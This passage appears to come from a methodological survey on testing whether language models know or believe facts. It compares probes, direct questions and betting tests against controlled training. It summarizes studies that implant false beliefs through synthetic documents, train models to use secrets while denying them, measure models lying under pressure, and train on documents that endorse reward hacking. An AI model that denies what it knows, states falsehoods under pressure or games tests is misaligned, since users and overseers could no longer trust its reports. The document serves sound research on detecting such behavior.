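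*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of both outputs and internal states rarely check their conclusions against the model's training data. Without that check, a tester can't tell whether methods that agree have found a stored fact or a shared guess.

### Diagnosing a disagreement about one fact

Suppose a tester finds that Gemma answers "BMW" when asked who makes the Volvo B58, while a probe scores "Volvo Buses" highest. She should first check noise, wording and grading, which are the most common explanations and the easiest to test. She can draw 100 samples instead of ten and reword the question as "Which company built the Volvo B58 bus?" If the model now answers "Volvo", its original answer was probably about BMW's B58 engine. She should also decide whether to accept "Volvo" as correct, and compare how the methods rank the answers before comparing verdicts that depend on a cut-off.

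If the disagreement persists, she should test whether the model can recognize the answer but not recall it. She can ask it to choose from a list of the companies in several shuffled orders, and she can let it reason before it answers freely. A model that reliably chooses "Volvo Buses" from the list but never produces it in a free answer has a problem with recall. The free answer and the probe then both give correct results, but about different abilities.

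If one of the methods is a betting test, the next possible cause to check is the payoffs, since a model may decline a bet out of caution rather than doubt about its answer. The tester can vary the penalty to check that the model's choices change accordingly, and ask for its confidence again after showing it the bet.

A researcher should test whether the probe transfers. The probe should also favor the right maker for other buses, score "BMW did not build the Volvo B58" as true, and rank "Volvo Buses" above decoys such as the makers of other vehicles. It should outperform the model's own probabilities after she fits those probabilities to the same labeled examples. A probe that fails these tests gives her little reason to think the model stores the fact.

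She should do all this before considering whether the model is misreporting what it knows. A bad prompt can produce both a confident probe and a confident wrong answer, so finding both is not enough. She would need to find that the model relies on the right answer elsewhere, for example by telling someone who needs parts for a B58 bus to contact Volvo, and that it gives the wrong answer only in particular circumstances, such as when the user seems to want it. Even then, the model may just have learned to agree with users, and she would have to rule that out to show that it is concealing the fact.

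## Which methods are right when the experimenter knows what the model was taught?

A direct question, a count of answers and a probe may all indicate that a model knows who made the Volvo B58 when it has only made a lucky guess. A stronger test of these methods is to invent a set of facts, train a model on half of them, and apply each method to both halves. The invented facts appear nowhere else, so the model can only have learned them from this training.

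The untaught facts show how often a method gives false positives. Suppose one method classifies 90 of 100 taught facts as known, but also 60 of 100 untaught ones. A taught fact is then only 1.5 times as likely to be classified as known as an untaught one. Another method classifies 60 of the taught facts and two of the untaught ones as known. It misses more taught facts, but the ratio is 30, so a positive result is much better evidence that the model knows the fact.

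### Biographies that a model can recite

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. They drew the first five details independently at random, so a model could not work out a person's university from their birthday.

They trained small models, with 124 to 682 million weights, from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained the models further on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

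With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly. When continuing a biography, they predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, even though they could learn to answer nearly every question about the first half, which shows that they could handle the question format. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name, so the other five details averaged about 5%. Some of that could be guessing, since "New York" is the right city for 13.7% of the employers.

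Varying the text made a large difference. The table shows results for the smallest model.

| Biographies for each person | Test questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five in different words, in a fixed order | 41 |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

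Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the reason with probes that predicted a detail, such as the employer, rather than whether a statement was true. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe that read the activations early in the biography identified the employer about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Just before the employer's name appeared, it succeeded almost every time. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, it succeeded as soon as the model had read the person's name. A second probe, for which the model read only the name, succeeded when the model could answer questions about the person and failed when it could not.

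The direct question and the name-only probe both indicate that the first model doesn't know where Anya works. This is correct in the sense that the model can't retrieve her employer from her name, but it has stored the employer, since it can recite her biography. Only the tests that supplied the earlier sentences revealed this. If a probe finds nothing in a short statement, the model may still have stored the fact in a form it can't retrieve from that statement.

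This also supports WikiProfile's use of continuations to test encoding. A model can't infer random details from the surrounding text, as it might with a real Wikipedia page, so a correct continuation has to come from memory. But the models in the one-biography experiment saw each biography at least 540 times, far more often than most facts appear in ordinary training.

Whether a model can retrieve a fact also depends on what else it learned. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies of each of 100,000 other people to the training data, and trained the model on questions only about these people. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about that group had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

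### Teaching a model something false

The facts about invented people don't contradict anything else the models learned. A harder test is to teach a model something that conflicts with what it already knows. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

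For each claim, the experimenters generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true, and trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. This is called synthetic document finetuning. For comparison, they also tried putting the claim in a persuasive prompt without any training, and editing particular weights directly.

The researchers asked open questions about each claim, asked about its consequences, and set tasks that depended on it, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked for rough estimates that the claim should affect, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained and prompted models used most of the false claims in all these tests, while the edited models did poorly.

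When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained models usually kept it, except for some claims that contradicted basic science or history. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

Direct questions are not enough to show that a model believes a claim. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it did well on open questions and multiple choice but poorly once they also told it to examine its own reasoning. Because they had asked it to pretend, its success on the direct questions was a false positive for belief. Challenging the model was a better test, though an imperfect one. People sometimes abandon real beliefs when they hear a good argument, and a model could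 defend a claim only because it tends not to back down. A tester should therefore argue just as hard against ordinary facts and compare how often the model gives up each kind of claim.

The original model already agreed with many of the false claims about events after its training data ended. These claims denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so they were more plausible than the truth. Without testing the original model, the researchers would have credited the documents with beliefs that it was already inclined to express. The scores for these events leave out refusals, which made up about 50% of the original model's responses to open questions and 20% of the trained model's.

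Even when the researchers knew what a model had been taught, their tests sometimes conflicted. The model that was taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Knowing what the model was taught doesn't settle whether it believes the law. It seems to treat the law as true in some situations and false in others, which a yes-or-no answer would hide.

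### Do implanted claims look true to a probe?

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The success rate was high for most claims, whether the model had learned them from documents or only read them in a prompt.

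The probe therefore agreed with the direct questions, and neither separated the claims that models defended from those they dropped. The probe may detect what is true in the context of a prompt, which would also explain why Ying and colleagues' probes worked on statements about Frodo. Or the prompted model may briefly have accepted the claim. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that an ordinary truth probe is a poor test of how firmly a model holds a belief.

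The researchers designed a second probe to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They taught 20 false and 20 true claims to Llama 3.1 8B through synthetic documents and added 20 topics that they had not taught. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The true claims they taught served as a control, because without them the probe could succeed by detecting which claims had come from the documents.

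This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have partly detected how normal a statement was. When the researchers removed the true claims from the probe's training data, it caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events. Part of what a probe detects in such tests can therefore be a trace of the teaching method, so a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim.

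Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, checked for false positives by reading the activations in a different way. They translated activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In a model trained on one false claim, these words were rare when the model dealt with that claim but much more common for false claims it had not been taught, so the training had not simply suppressed them for all false claims. For the untaught claims, the model had to read answers written by another model, which could have affected the comparison, but the results were similar when they used only the prompt.

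Another of their controls was less reassuring. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and subtracted the average probability of "real" for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real ones. Training on a single false claim reduced this difference. A model may therefore accept its taught claim partly because it has become more likely to accept invented things in general, which a tester who ran only the first control would have missed.

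Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model to believe whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt. After training on documents about 10,000 false claims, the model acted on 86% of new false claims when answering simple questions, without mentioning where they came from, compared with 9% for the original model. They then rewarded it for acting on such claims without citing the prompt. They warn that the same behavior is weaker evidence of belief after this training, because the model may have learned only how to pass the test.

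### A belief that later training did not respect

A real belief should also influence what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with a claim about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task). The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Afterwards, the model expressed this view when asked, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate.

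The researchers then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, but a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable prevented this. If the documents had made the model believe this too, they should have had a similar effect. Instead, the models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misaligned behavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the prompt.

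This result is only weak evidence about factual beliefs, because the documents taught a view about what is acceptable and may also have strengthened the association between cheating and other misconduct. But a tester who had stopped after the questions and debates would have predicted the wrong outcome.

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, and others gave advice that suited the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions.

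Because the models denied their secrets, the researchers tested whether the models had learned them by using tasks that required the secret, such as choosing between two answers when the right one depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt. The original models did little or no better than chance without the secret.

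A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret from each method's output. Direct questions usually produced denials, which gave the auditor no useful information. The most successful methods had the trained model continue a text instead of answering in its usual role. With these methods, the auditor guessed the user's gender and the coded instructions correctly more than 90% of the time. Almost no method worked well on the secret word, because the training had strongly suppressed that word.

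Reading the activations also helped the auditor with gender and the coded instructions, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. The readings were generally more useful when the model was doing something that required the secret. As with the biographies, what an internal method finds depends on what the prompt makes the model retrieve.

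The same readings from the original models gave the auditor almost no help, so the readings from the trained models were not merely prompting good guesses. The original models' readings helped slightly with the coded instructions, which the original Llama could already partly decode. The researchers also found that their own earlier draft had overstated how well the internal methods found the secret word, because training the Gemma models on a narrow set of conversations had left traces of the secret throughout the activations. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

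These results probably overstate how easily an outsider could find an unknown secret. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and a random guess at the user's gender would be right half the time. A secret acquired over several stages of training might also be harder to detect than one taught in a single stage.

### Statements made under pressure

Models can also misstate facts without any special training. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 examples to compare what 30 models said under pressure with what they said without it. To find a model's belief, they asked a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the answers agreed, they counted that answer as the belief. Then they gave the model a reason to say something false, such as by asking it to write a public statement for an organization that the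 truth would embarrass.

GPT-4o contradicted its neutral answer in 44.5% of cases, Grok 2 in 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or earlier. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation gave more accurate neutral answers but were not more honest under pressure.

Nobody had taught the models these facts on purpose, so the results depend on whether the neutral answers express the models' beliefs. A model trained like Cywiński and colleagues' might deny a fact when asked neutrally too, and the benchmark would then record the denial as its belief. The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic grading 86.4% of the time, but this only checks whether the grader interpreted the responses correctly. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of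 cases. This is some evidence that the neutral answers express beliefs, but it also relies on asking the model directly.

MASK supports the claim that pressure changes what models say more strongly than the claim that neutral questions reveal what they believe. A researcher could test the second claim by teaching a model invented facts, confirming that it uses them in other tasks, and then applying pressure.

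### What the training record leaves open

A model may fail to learn a fact that its training text contained. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to accept a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. If a probe finds no sign of a claim after 500 documents, the model may not have learned it. The researcher therefore needs separate evidence that the teaching worked, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we check for an implanted belief in much the same way as for any other. Allen-Zhu and Li largely avoid this circularity, because a model that recites random details must have stored them. Beliefs have no equivalent of exact recitation, so the problem is harder to avoid when testing for them.

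A researcher also can't use false claims to test for knowledge in the philosophers' sense, since nobody can know something false. If a model confidently says that cakes bake at 450°F, a method that detects its confidence has correctly detected a belief. To test a method for detecting knowledge, the researcher would have to teach the model facts that could not have been in its earlier training data, such as unpublished measurements.

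Even then, the model might store those facts differently from what it learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues added each claim to an already trained model through thousands of documents on one subject, whereas a model usually learns a fact from texts scattered among billions of others. Allen-Zhu and Li removed this difference by training from scratch, but their models were tiny by current standards. Success on taught facts is useful evidence that a method works, but the method may still do worse on facts the model learned in ordinary training.

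A researcher could add a betting test to any of these designs. She might teach some invented facts in 500 documents and others in 10,000, leave a third group untaught, and let the model answer or abstain under several penalties for wrong answers. If its bets reflect what it learned, it should answer questions about the most heavily taught facts even when the penalty is high, and abstain on the untaught ones. This would test whether the bets rank the facts by how heavily they were taught, but not whether they reveal the right credence, because the training record doesn't specify one. If 80% of the documents name one inventor and 20% name another, a model might reasonably hold a credence of 0.8 in the first, or be almost certain of it because most sources agree.
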